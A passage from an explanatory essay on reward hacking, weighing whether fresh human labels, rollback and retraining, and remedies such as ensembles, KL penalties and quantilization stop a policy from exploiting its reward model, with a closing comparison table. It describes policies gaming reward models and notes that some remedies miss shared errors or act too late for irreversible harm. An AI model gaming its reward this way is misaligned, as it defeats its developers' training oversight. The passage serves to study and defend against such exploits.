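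Defenders of the essay agreed that this could work in principle but questioned how many labels it would need. A few rounds may be enough if correcting one exploit also corrects many similar ones. But if people have to label almost every exploit separately, the number of labels could grow exponentially, and developers might as well give feedback to the policy directly. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, so the defenders saw no reason to expect accidental adversarial training to do better. They also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could teach a system habits that later training would hide rather than remove.

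Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds of about 1,000 examples each, which suggests that corrections can generalize. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a new adversary after nine rounds of attack and defence. But that is a harder test than the critics had in mind, because the adversary could train for as long as it needed against a program that no longer changed. In ordinary training with fresh labels, the reward model changes too.

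The critics' argument is strongest when people can recognize exploits and undo their effects. It doesn't apply to a planner whose first exploit does permanent damage.

As a compromise, the essay also suggested that developers could periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected reward model. The system would then lose whatever it had learned from the old errors, and the reward model would only have to avoid repeatedly rewarding the same exploit. This would require more training, but comparing the two versions of the system could also reveal exploits that people had missed.

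### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Against near optima | Against far optima |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small edits | Makes exploits harder to find, mainly for the kinds of edit used in training | Can help if fragile patterns cause the error, but leaves wrong trends in place |
| Adversarial training on a policy's exploits | Corrects the exploits that the policy finds | Does the same, but misses errors that both reward models share |
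| Removing known directions from the score | Works for known exploits | Works only if the same directions cause the error |
| Smoothing, as in RoMA | Flattens narrow spikes | Delays the harm from a long slope |
| Ensembles | Help against quirks of one network | Help where the members' slopes differ, but not against a shared trend |
| Low confidence around noise (ACET) | Helps somewhat with images | Works near the noise used in training, but less well on other unfamiliar inputs |
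| Conservative objective models | Lower only the errors that the training search reaches | Lower the score where the training search ends, but not beyond |
| Penalties on unfamiliar inputs | Do little if the exploit looks familiar | Work if the penalty grows faster than the score and the detector stays accurate |
| Caps and layer normalization | Limit the gain only if it would exceed the cap | Limit the size of the score, but not where its maximum lies |
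| KL penalty | Does little if the exploit is already common | Usually keeps the policy close, but can fail with heavy-tailed scores |
| Quantilization | Limits harm if the starting policy rarely causes it | Gives the same guarantee at any distance |
| Fresh human labels | Correct exploits that people notice | Add data where the policy has gone, but may come too late for irreversible actions |
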